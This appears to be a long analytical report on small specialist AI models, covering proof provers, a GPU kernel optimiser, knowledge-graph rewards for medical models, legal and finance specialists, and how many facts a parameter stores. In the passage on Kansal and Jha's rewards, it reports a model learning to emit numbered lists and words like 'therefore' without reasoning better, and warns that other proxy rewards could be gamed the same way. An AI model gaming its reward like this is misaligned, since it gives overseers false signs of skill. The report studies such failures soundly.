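The 97% is the chance that at least one of the 32 answers is correct. An answer picked at random would still be correct only 10% of the time. Finding a correct one requires a verifier, and a slightly unreliable verifier loses much of the benefit. On average, 3.2 of the 32 answers are correct and 28.8 are wrong. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and one in twenty wrong answers would accept about 1.4 wrong answers, so roughly 30% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Using Lean as the verifier nearly removes this problem,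 but using a language model does not.

The formula also applies to individual problems, not to an average over a test. In *OProver*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a Lean prover with 32 billion parameters on PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition. The model solved 6.4% of them with 8 tries per problem and 11.3% with 256. If every problem had offered the same chance of success, 32 times as many tries would have raised 6.4% to 1 − 0.936^32, or about 88%. The model evidently had a fair chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest, so more tries hardly helped on those.

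Researchers usually report the result of repeated tries as "pass@k". To estimate it, they sample *n* answers per problem, count the *m* correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Ma and colleagues used n = 64 and k = 32. If 2 of the 64 answers to a problem are correct, that problem contributes 1 − (32 × 31)/(64 × 63), or about 75%.

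A model can also use extra computation to revise its answers. SU-01 writes a proof, looks for errors, repairs them, and rechecks the proof. It accepts a proof that passes its own check five times in a row and gives up after ten failures in a row. Each run allows up to 30 cycles, and each problem up to 10 runs. On one set of competition problems, the typical repair took 83,000 tokens and the typical check 29,000. At those lengths, a problem that used every cycle of every run would take more than 30 million tokens.

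### QED-Nano and SU-01

QED-Nano is the smallest of these models, and Qu and colleagues published its scores after each stage. They tested it on two sets of proof problems and one set of problems with final answers, all at about the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the world's best school students.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
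|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 4 billion parameters | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, its teacher | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

With many attempts, QED-Nano roughly equals a teacher 170 times its size. The last stage combines summaries of parallel attempts into new ones and uses about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. A procedure that used 1.6 million tokens scored 54.0% on IMO-ProofBench, and one that used 237,000 scored 44.0%. The larger models in the table answered only once, so the comparison doesn't show that QED-Nano is as capable as they are when all of them can keep working. The comparison is still reasonable for someone who wants good proofs at low cost,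 since Qu and colleagues put QED-Nano's running cost at no more than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

QED-Nano is fairly unlikely to have seen the test problems in training, because its developers removed all problems from 2025 competitions from the training data and searched the rest for close matches with the two proof tests. The grading is a weaker point, since Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs. An experienced member of the team reviewed a sample and agreed with most of Gemini's marks, though they were occasionally slightly too high.

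Li, Zhan and colleagues gave SU-01 a harder test, the six problems of the 2025 IMO, each worth 7 points. In a single pass it scored 21, according to a model grader. When it repeatedly checked and repaired its proofs, it scored 35, the threshold for a gold medal. Three former olympiad gold medallists marked these final proofs independently, and the lowest of their marks counted.

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad is better evidence, because it took place after the release of the teacher model whose solutions SU-01 had learned from. SU-01 scored 15 in a single pass. With repeated checking it scored 35, which was ten points above the gold threshold and equal to the best of 340 human competitors. It did well when it could turn a problem into algebra, for example by replacing a geometric figure with complex numbers. The one problem it failed in each contest involved a combinatorial argument that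 is hard to turn into algebra.

SU-01's intermediate scores show how much its gains depended on what the verifier checked. In the first 96 steps of reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards only for correct final answers. Its score on final-answer problems rose from 60% to 77%, and its score on hard proofs rose from 15% to 25%. For the next 104 steps, DeepSeekMath-V2 judged the whole argument. The final-answer score barely changed, but the hard-proof score rose to 38%, and repeated checking later raised it to nearly 50%.

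Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model from the chip company Nvidia with the same total and active size as SU-01, also scored 35 on the 2025 IMO. One former gold medallist, who is an author of the paper, marked five of the solutions. The team expected the proof for Problem 2, a very long calculation, to be difficult for a person to check, so they used a model grader, which gave it full marks. There is reason for caution about that mark, because QED-Nano's human and machine graders disagreed most on Problem 2. The machine marked a similar calculation much more favourably than the human, who found an algebraic error and too many gaps. Losing one point would put Nemotron-Cascade 2 below the gold threshold. SU-01 also solved Problem 2 by calculation, but all three human graders gave its proof full marks.

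The two 30-billion-parameter models reached the same score after very different training. Li, Zhan and colleagues count about 26.6 million worked examples in Nemotron-Cascade 2's training, nearly 80 times as many as in SU-01's. But Nemotron-Cascade 2's examples also covered conversation, science, software engineering and other subjects, and SU-01's base model had already been trained in olympiad physics, so the ratio overstates the difference in how many examples are needed to train a model in mathematics.

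### OProver against a larger prover

OProver writes proofs in Lean, so grading errors are a much smaller concern. For each theorem, it retrieves similar proofs from a library, writes an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Proofs that pass go into the library and into the next round of training. By the end, the collection held 6.9 million verified proofs of 1.8 million statements.

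The error messages matter most. OProver's 32-billion-parameter version solved 11.3% of PutnamBench. It would have solved 7.0% without the error messages, and 5.9% without either the error messages or the library. A version with 8 billion parameters solved 9.0%, more than the best result in the comparison for an earlier 32-billion-parameter prover.

Ma and colleagues report that OProver beat LongCat-Flash-Prover, which has 560 billion parameters, on three of five tests. They compared it with the larger model writing a whole proof at once, both with and without Lean's feedback. They left out the larger model's third and strongest mode, in which it first sketches the proof as a series of smaller claims and then proves each one. The table shows pass@32 for both models.

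| Test | OProver-32B | LongCat, whole proofs with feedback | LongCat, sketch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 93.3% | 90.2% | 93.9% |
| ProverBench | 58.2% | 57.9% | 66.5% |
| PutnamBench | 11.3% | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 22.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| ProofNet | 33.2% | 36.1% | 47.3% |

The larger model wins all five in its best mode. Ma and colleagues limited their claim to provers that write whole proofs, which is a legitimate category, but their results don't show that a 32-billion-parameter system proves more theorems than the 560-billion-parameter one.

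Even the middle column is not a fair comparison, because the two teams counted tries differently. LongCat's 32 tries included every revision, while each of OProver's 32 was a chain of several revisions, so its 11.3% on PutnamBench took 256 tries in all. OProver's score rose steadily from 6.4% at 8 tries, so it would probably have solved 8 or 9% with 32 in all, less than LongCat's 10.4%. The LongCat team had also corrected some faulty problem statements, so the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same problems.

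Still, OProver performs impressively for its size. It also beat a 671-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek on all five tests, although the difference in how tries were counted probably helped it there too. Neither OProver nor LongCat is close to the best result on PutnamBench. The LongCat team lists Seed-Prover 1.5, a system whose parameters are not public, at 87.9%, with an unknown number of tries.

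### Little Dragon

Little Dragon, a model trained by Tang and colleagues, has the largest reported lead over leading general models. It optimises kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. A kernel's speed depends on how it divides up the work and where it stores intermediate results. These choices interact, and a bad combination can be hundreds of times slower than a good one.

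The open-source compiler TVM, which turns code into instructions for a particular chip, can search for good combinations by trial and error. Tang and colleagues ran this search on 54,116 workloads and kept the scripts that produced fast, correct kernels. They fine-tuned their model to write scripts for unoptimised kernels and to improve scripts that were already fairly good. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for the correctness and measured speed of its own scripts.

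They then compared it with six other models on new workloads, using one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The first two columns of figures cover scripts or kernels written from scratch, and the last covers improvements to an existing script. Incorrect outputs count as failures in every column.

| Model | Correct | Correct and over 10 times faster than TVM's default | At least twice as fast as the existing script |
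|---|---|---|---|
| Little Dragon | 91.3% | 77.7% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4% | 6.0% | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.9% | 14.6% | 4.7% |

Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as Little Dragon. But the rival models had no training on this task. When writing from scratch, they also had to produce a complete kernel in TVM's specialised language, while Little Dragon wrote optimisation scripts in a compact format it had seen in tens of thousands of examples. When improving a kernel, the rivals had to use that format too. The researchers scored each output without allowing revisions, so the rivals could not compile a kernel and use the error message to fix it.

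GPT-6 Astra's 9.4% probably reflects this set-up more than a poor understanding of graphics processors. Among kernels that worked, 64% of Astra's were more than ten times faster than the default, compared with 58% of Opus 5's and 85% of Little Dragon's. Little Dragon is still ahead, but by much less than the overall figures of 77.7% and 6.0% suggest. The true gap could be wider, because Astra's few correct kernels may have been for easier workloads. A fairer test would let every model compile, measure and revise for the same amount of time or money.

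Little Dragon's advantage over TVM's own search is more informative, because the search supplied the model's training examples. In a typical comparison, the model took about 1/39 of the time and produced a faster kernel. For one attention operation, a central part of language models, it took less than two minutes to produce a script that ran 44 times faster than the default, while the search took nearly three hours to reach 34 times. The model therefore went beyond the search results it had learned from, at least within the time the search had. Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed. In the 102 cases where the fine-tuned model and the final model both got a new task right on their first output, the final model's kernel was faster 88 times.

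### How much comes from larger models?

All four specialists depended on other systems for their training, to differing degrees. Without repeated attempts, QED-Nano gained 19 points on IMO-ProofBench from fine-tuning on its teacher's proofs and half a point from reinforcement learning. On the other two tests, reinforcement learning added 10 points or more. SU-01 relied on large models both to write its worked solutions and to grade its proofs. It still scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench in a single pass, slightly more than the model that wrote its worked solutions, which scored 56.0% and is over 20 times as large.

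OProver and Little Dragon depended less on leading models because they used Lean and TVM. Existing provers wrote many of OProver's first proofs, but Lean's checks determined which ones were kept. Kimi-K3 wrote the explanations in Little Dragon's examples, but the scripts came from TVM's search, so Kimi-K3's mistakes could not introduce errors into them. When a program can find or check good answers, a developer should therefore be able to train a specialist without access to a leading model. Nobody has yet shown this for proofs in ordinary language with a model of comparable size and skill.

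Training also takes far more hardware than running the finished model. Li, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned SU-01 on 8 graphics processors, then used 64 for reinforcement learning and another 32 to run the grader. After training, anyone with a copy of the specialist can run it without the teacher or the grader.

### Medal thresholds and professional experts

An olympiad gold medal means less than "expert level" might suggest. About one IMO contestant in twelve receives gold, and all of them are school students. They have four and a half hours for three problems, whereas SU-01 had a limit on cycles, not time. In 2025, a few students solved Problem 6, which both SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 failed. Unlike most questions in mathematical research, the problems have known solutions that a good student can find in an afternoon.

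General models have reached the same medal threshold. On a set of research-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology, SU-01 scored 11.7%, the best result among models of its size but far below the 36.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and physics, so the score is a poor measure of its ability in its own domain, but it does show a large gap between competition skill and research skill in general.

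The closest comparison with a coordinated group is Nemotron-Cascade 2's result on the 2025 ICPC world finals, a programming competition in which teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The model's solutions to 10 of the 12 problems passed the official test cases, which is enough for a gold medal. The best human team solved 11. A professional team with modern tools and weeks to work would be a much stronger opponent.

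For graphics processors, such an opponent already exists in Nvidia's libraries, which its engineers have spent years tuning for operations such as matrix multiplication. Anyone with an Nvidia processor can time a new kernel against them. Tang and colleagues measured Little Dragon's speed against TVM's default and TVM's search, so they have shown that it beats an automatic tool and several untrained rivals, but not that it beats Nvidia's engineers.

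## Can it be done in fields where no program can check the answer?

It can be done to some extent. Developers have trained specialist models for medicine, law and finance by replacing the checking program with a store of accepted facts, experts' checklists or the decisions of a firm's own staff. Several of these models beat leading general models on tests that resemble their training. There is no good evidence yet that any of them beats the experts in its field, and some of the tests could not have shown this even if it were true.

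### Why judgement is hard to mark

The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof in seconds. Two good cardiologists may disagree about whether an 85-year-old should have valve surgery without either making a mistake, because they weigh its risks differently. An engineer who decides how much extra steel a bridge needs to allow for rust may wait decades to find out whether it was enough.

Much expertise is also unwritten. Investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater can tell at a glance that a threat of new tariffs on China matters to markets and that a story about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland doesn't. But they get stuck trying to explain how they decide, according to Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, written by Bridgewater's AI team in June 2026.

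### A graph in place of a verifier

Belova and colleagues argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have formal structures to build on. They propose to build similar structures for other fields, starting with a trusted corpus such as university textbooks, peer-reviewed articles and companies' internal reports. They expect a small model trained on this text alone to learn the field's facts and vocabulary, but not to combine the facts well. The next step is therefore to turn the text into a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two things joined by a named relation, for example "aspirin, may treat, heart attack".

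*GraphMERT* (2025) presents a model for this step that extracts facts in that form from sentences in a field's literature. The medical specialists described below did not depend on it. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, used an existing graph of 9,958 diseases, drugs and other medical terms with 44,561 links, which other researchers had built from an expert-curated medical vocabulary and a drug database. They therefore tested what a model can learn from a good graph, but not whether software can extract one from textbooks. The untested step matters for law and banking, which, as Dedhia and colleagues acknowledge, have no standard graph.

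### From path to question to reward

Suppose that a graph contains these two facts:

- metformin (a common diabetes drug), may cause, vitamin B12 deficiency
- vitamin B12 deficiency, may cause, nerve damage

A program picks metformin as a starting point and follows randomly chosen links for two steps. It then passes the path to a language model, with instructions to write a multiple-choice question that connects the two ends without stating the links. The model might write:

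*A 67-year-old woman has taken metformin for twelve years. Her blood sugar is well controlled, but her feet have gone numb. What is the most likely cause? A. An overactive thyroid. B. Vitamin B12 deficiency. C. Diabetes. D. A slipped disc.*

The path makes B the official answer, but a doctor could reasonably defend C because diabetes itself often damages nerves. The doctor would order a blood test before deciding. The method works around the lack of a verifier by asking only questions whose answers are fixed in advance, so its reliability depends on whether those answers are right.

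Dedhia and colleagues filtered their questions for this reason. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote each question, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning that followed the path to the answer. Two models then checked the question and the reasoning, and the researchers kept a question only if both models approved it. However, one of the two was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had written the question.

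Fine-tuning on the questions, reasoning and answers produced QwQ-Med-3. For its successor, Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, added reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts. A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The reasoning then earns

1.2 × (share of the path's terms that it mentions) + 0.3 if it mentions at least two,

up to a maximum of 1.5, with a deduction for repetitive text. The software compares individual words, but counting each term as one item gives these rewards for the invented question:

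| Attempt | Answer | Terms mentioned | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the numbness to the deficiency and the deficiency to metformin | Right | 3 of 3 | 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 |
| Discusses all three, then blames diabetes | Wrong | 3 of 3 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Mentions only the deficiency and picks it | Right | 1 of 3 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Discusses metformin and nerve damage but never the vitamin | Wrong | 2 of 3 | −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 |

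The best attempt gets the highest reward, but a wrong answer that mentions every term gets the same reward as a right answer that mentions only one. The reward also doesn't depend on the direction of the links, so reasoning that gave nerve damage as the cause of the vitamin deficiency would still receive the full 1.5.

Kansal and Jha tried other rewards on a model with 8 billion parameters. One reward favoured numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore", and the model learned to produce these without reasoning better. When they combined all their rewards, accuracy fell from 70.9% before reinforcement learning to 55.2%.

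In the same experiments, rewarding only the final answer, with the heavy penalty for mistakes, raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.5%. Adding the path reward raised it to 82.2%. So the graph probably helped mainly by supplying thousands of questions with fixed answers, and marking the reasoning against the path helped a little more.

### Results on ICD-Bench

QwQ-Med-3 has 32 billion parameters. Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned it on 24,000 questions from paths of one to three steps, which took about 20 hours on eight data-centre processors. They tested it on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions they had generated in the same way, with 245 for each of 15 groups of diseases. QwQ-Med-3 beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every group, but it could make up to 16 attempts and take a majority vote, whereas o3 and Gemini answered once.

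The successor has only 14 billion parameters. Kansal and Jha fine-tuned it on 19,660 questions and used another 5,000 for reinforcement learning. It scored 83.6% on ICD-Bench, compared with 76.0% for a version fine-tuned on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. When each model's answer was chosen by a vote over 16 attempts, the successor scored higher than QwQ-Med-3 on the hardest questions (59.1% to 49.7%) and lower on the easiest (94.2% to 96.8%).

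Kansal and Jha emphasise their model's results on longer paths. It was trained on paths of up to three steps, yet it scored 89.3% on five-step questions, its best result at any length. They compared it with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in a chart but did not give those models' exact scores. Their model was more accurate on the long paths, where the general models' accuracy levelled off or fell.

This is weaker evidence of long reasoning than it seems. ICD-Bench has only 225 five-step questions, and path length is a poor guide to difficulty. On the questions that QwQ-Med-3's base model most often got wrong, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.8%. A question may also require little of the reasoning in its path. In one of Kansal and Jha's examples, a 17-year-old with bone cancer may need a drug to rebuild muscle. The path runs from the cancer through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide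 and pregnancy to a steroid. The model correctly chose the risk of birth defects without mentioning brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Its response also included the false claim that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age.

### Same graph, same question-writer

The training and test questions came from the same graph and the same question-writing process. Dedhia and colleagues removed training questions that had the same whole path as a test question or very similar wording. They allowed parts of paths to recur because they wanted the model to learn individual facts and then combine them in new ways. Kansal and Jha describe their training and test sets as strictly separate in one passage, but they acknowledge in an appendix that most test questions share at least one fact with the training set.

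They reply that overlap made no clear difference. The model scored 82.0% on questions that shared no facts with the training set and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three. The second figure is very uncertain because only about 37 questions were in that group, and two more correct answers would have raised it to 84%. The 82.0% is better evidence, since it shows that remembering particular facts or chains cannot explain most of the score.

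The remaining explanations are that the model may have become better at medical reasoning, or that it may have learned how this question-writer builds questions and which answers it tends to mark correct. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had no practice with this writer's questions. Questions from other sources can help separate these explanations, and Dedhia and colleagues tested QwQ-Med-3 on four sets of them.

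| Test | Base model, one answer | QwQ-Med-3, one answer | Base model, voting | QwQ-Med-3, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.6% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| PubMedQA | 71.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| MedMCQA | 69.3% | 71.0% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 90.5% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 92.9% |

On the outside tests, the specialist gained an average of one point with single answers and less than half a point with voting. On ICD-Bench it had beaten its base model and the other open models by 10 to 20 points. Dedhia and colleagues reply that the outside tests mostly measure recall, and the base model's high scores on two of them left little room to improve. But the specialist got worse on one test, MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams and describes patients much as ICD-Bench does. Familiarity with the question-writer therefore probably explains much of the gain on ICD-Bench.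 Kansal and Jha tested the newer model only on ICD-Bench.

Another weakness is that language models approved the answer key. In the question that opens Kansal and Jha's paper, the official answer lists overactive complement, a group of immune proteins, as part of the cause, although the patient's complement levels are normal. That answer may still be the best of the four options. But if some official answers are wrong, a model that had learned the question-writer's habits would outscore a good doctor on those questions.

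### Checklists for legal work

Another approach is to train directly on experts' judgement. In *Do Smaller AI Models Threaten the Big Technology Companies?*, a *Financial Times* article that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) compared a specialist model for the legal profession with one for a single investment firm. They suggested that the firm's advantage might last longer because outside models cannot access its private knowledge.

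The legal specialist came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and Fireworks, which sells computing for training and running open models. They used Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model receives a client's documents and a partner's instructions and must produce a finished piece of work. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a model passes only if its work meets every item. Fireworks ran the open model Kimi K2.6 on such tasks and fine-tuned it on its successful attempts. On 100 other tasks, Kimi passed 11 before fine-tuning and 15 after, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14.

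A lead of one task means very little, and Fireworks later treated a one-task gain on this benchmark as noise. Claude also met more of the individual checklist items, with an average score of 91.1% against the specialist's 87.6%. The difference in running costs was much clearer, at $84 for the specialist and $954 for Claude over the 100 tasks. (*Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of the *Financial Times* article by the law firm CMS, wrongly describes this as a difference in training costs.) Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, so the specialist was not compact.

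In August 2026 Harvey went further with Tenet, a specialist based on the larger Kimi K3. Harvey trained it with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal tasks, with an average of 50 checklist items each. Training involved more than 10,000 attempts, so there were roughly half a million items to mark. A lawyer marking one a minute would need more than four years of full-time work, so Harvey used Kimi K2.6 to mark them. Training raised the share of unseen tasks that the model passed by 9 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Tenet still failed at least one item on about four in five of those tasks.

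Tenet also improved on benchmarks from other companies, so it is less likely to have merely learned Harvey's style of checklist. Some of that improvement may come from the surrounding software, since Harvey's software alone raised the untrained Kimi K3 from 58.8% to 67.5% on one of these benchmarks. On the hard part of another, which tests professional reasoning, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that Harvey calls statistically insignificant.

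### One firm's judgement

Bridgewater's specialist learned six tasks, such as deciding whether an article matters to a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. The team paid non-experts to label documents, but many of the labels were wrong. They then trained a model on these labels, and where its answer differed from the label, an investor decided which was right. This saved a lot of expert time, although it would miss any mistake that the labellers made consistently enough for the model to learn it.

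The final model agreed with the investors on 84.7% of the test documents, compared with 78.2% for the best general model. It made 29.8% fewer errors and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The general models had instructions from Bridgewater's experts but no training on the labelled examples. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the companies themselves, and that both have a commercial interest in them. The final model also has 235 billion parameters, too many for a compact system.

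Bridgewater says on its page for *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* that its goal is an artificial investor that matches or exceeds human experts in everything they do. These six tasks cannot provide evidence that a model exceeds them, because an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the firm's investors. Thinking Machines doesn't report how often two investors agree. If they agree only 85% of the time, the specialist already agrees with them about as often as a colleague would.

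Harvey and the company Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 100 million tokens of synthetic client files from an imaginary firm, and it learned to find relevant past cases. Harvey reports that this smaller model performed about as well as leading general models at a tenth of the cost per query. Training a model to remember where things are in an archive is easier than training it to exercise judgement, because the files contain the answer.

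### What could replace the verifier?

Later outcomes are the most obvious substitute for a program that checks answers. Hospitals eventually confirm many diagnoses, and Microsoft's diagnostic study marked its answers against confirmed diagnoses. But an outcome often depends on what people did in the meantime. The computer scientist Rich Caruana has described a model, trained on hospital records, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

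Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes contests in which eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks at a time. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, but two weeks is too short to tell a good investor from a lucky one. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* discusses a longer test, a Tsinghua University experiment in which ten models traded Chinese shares over more than two years of past prices. The researchers hid the companies' identities because a model may have read during training how a company's shares later performed. Five models beat the market index, and the best earned 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. After the researchers removed the effects of general market trends and investment styles, only one model showed any skill at choosing shares, and that skill added 0.2%. A developer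 who rewarded raw returns would mostly have trained the models to take whichever risks happened to pay off.

Experiments deal with some of these problems. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a treatment, so doctors' choices cannot distort the comparison. But trials are slow, so developers would be tempted to reward a model for something that changes sooner than the result they care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. A trial published in 1989 found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular beats. A model rewarded for steadier heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs. Engineers face the same problem when they use a month-long test to judge whether a part will last thirty years.

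The remaining option is agreement among experts who answer separately, without knowing which answers came from a machine. This removes some bias, but not the mistakes that experts share. Suppose a panel is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right (80.75% of the time) or both are wrong (0.75%), so the model scores 81.5% for agreement. A model that always gave the panel's answer, including its mistakes, would score 100%. Training on agreement would therefore push the better model towards the panel's errors while its score improved.

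## How small can a specialist be?

A specialist can be very small if its domain requires skill but few facts, but it must be larger if it has to store many facts. A model's total parameters limit how much it can store, while its active parameters and the length of its answer determine how much computation it does. Developers can often make up for a small model's limited computation by letting it generate a longer answer. But reasoning can't recover a fact the model never stored, such as the year a bridge opened.

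### How much fits in a parameter?

The size of a fact can be measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge language models store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and specifying one of 263 employers takes 8. A whole biography takes about 50 bits. They trained models on these biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

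The answer was about 2 bits per parameter, for models of many sizes and shapes. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that makes

4 billion × 2 bits = 8 billion bits = 1 gigabyte,

or about 160 million of the invented biographies.

A model reaches this figure only if its training data presents each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter. Irrelevant text can reduce storage even more. When it made up seven-eighths of the training text, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without it, although the loss was slight after 1,000. This favours specialists, because a developer targeting one domain can leave out irrelevant text and repeat the rest.

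Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the models lost no capacity. At 4 bits, their capacity fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, so in 4 gigabytes of memory, 4 billion parameters at 8 bits would hold more facts (1 gigabyte) than 8 billion at 4 bits (0.7 gigabytes). Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and better ones may lose less. The loss can be hard to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes heavily compressed small models that still write rare words they can no longer define.

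Later estimates are of the same order of magnitude. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give a 4-billion-parameter model a capacity of 1.8 gigabytes. For a specialist, 2 bits per parameter is probably the better guide, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions about what they had learned, whereas Morris and colleagues' models memorised random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter stored at least 2 bits per added parameter, so one with 50 million parameters could add about 12 megabytes of facts.

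Models that use only some of their parameters for each token still store facts in all of them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much as models of the same total size that used 8.8% of their parameters for each token.

### Which domains fit?

At 2 bits per parameter, one can estimate how large a model a given body of knowledge requires.

| What the model must store | Information | Parameters needed |
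|---|---|---|
| The 44,561 links in the medical graph that Dedhia and colleagues used | About 1.4 million bits | 0.7 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li's 20 million biographies | About 1 billion bits | 0.5 billion |
| The facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks | Under 14 billion bits | Under 7 billion |
| The exact text of 10 million court judgments | About 250 billion bits | 125 billion |

The first row assumes 31 bits per link, enough to identify two of the graph's 9,958 terms and one of a few dozen relations. The third is Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate. The last assumes 5,000 words per judgment and about one bit per letter, a classic estimate for English. Storing only the outcome and main principle of each case would take far fewer bits, but a lawyer who quotes judgments also needs the wording.

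These figures cover storage alone and assume ideal training. The medical graph would fit in a network smaller than any useful language model, but a model that stored nothing else couldn't read a question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate, that storing every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters if the model saw each fact 100 times. The limited number of exposures should account for only a factor of two in the difference. Wikidata also covers many more obscure things than a textbook does, but that may not explain the rest, so it would be unwise to plan a specialist with no spare capacity.

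In tests of real models, knowledge grows slowly with size. Li put about 1,300 questions to 201 models, ranging from famous facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On Li's fitted line, a model with 4 billion parameters answers about 34% of the questions correctly and one with a trillion answers 72%. Total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters did. However, these were mostly general models, and nobody had trained them to concentrate on Li's questions. A specialist with most of its capacity devoted to one subject should do better on that subject.

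Mathematical skill needs far fewer parameters than broad knowledge does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best scores that models of a given size can reach after further training. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimates were about 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge of many subjects. Larger base models still did better on MMLU-Pro after further training.

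### Keeping the facts in a database

A specialist can look up some information instead of storing it all in its parameters. With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. An ordinary 2-terabyte disk holds 2,000 times as much as the gigabyte of facts in a 4-billion-parameter model. AlphaFold works roughly this way when it searches its databases of protein sequences. Li also cites experiments in which language models were unreliable on obscure facts but succeeded once they could look them up.

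The model still needs enough knowledge to search well and to recognise a useful result. For example, a search for fever, rash and sore joints might return forty diseases. To choose among them, the model has to identify which details matter, such as whether the rash or the fever came first, and it may need to request unmentioned ones, such as recent travel or a tick bite. A database can supply a page on each disease, but the model needs enough medical knowledge to compare all forty.

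Retrieval therefore helps most when a question depends on one or two facts that are easy to find. It helps less when experts rely on thousands of half-remembered cases to notice that something is odd, because they wouldn't know what to look up. Retrieval also requires more computation, since the model has to read every retrieved passage.

### Trading size for computation

A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes: a multiplication and an addition. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, and one with 104 billion active parameters needs 208 billion. The small model can write 26 tokens for the cost of one from the large model. (The rule leaves out the work of consulting earlier text, so very long answers cost somewhat more.)

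QED-Nano, the 4-billion-parameter prover, wrote about 2 million tokens per problem to match its teacher's single attempts. At 26 of its tokens to one of the larger model's, this is equivalent to a response of about 77,000 tokens from the larger model, which is long but not unreasonable.

Whether the extra tokens help depends on how often the small model succeeds. Suppose the large model solves a problem 60% of the time and a verifier can reliably recognise a correct answer. On the same budget, the small model gets 26 tries.

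- If each try has a 5% chance, at least one succeeds 74% of the time, and the small model is the better choice.
- If each try has a 0.1% chance, at least one succeeds less than 3% of the time. Matching the large model would take more than 900 tries, at 35 times its cost.

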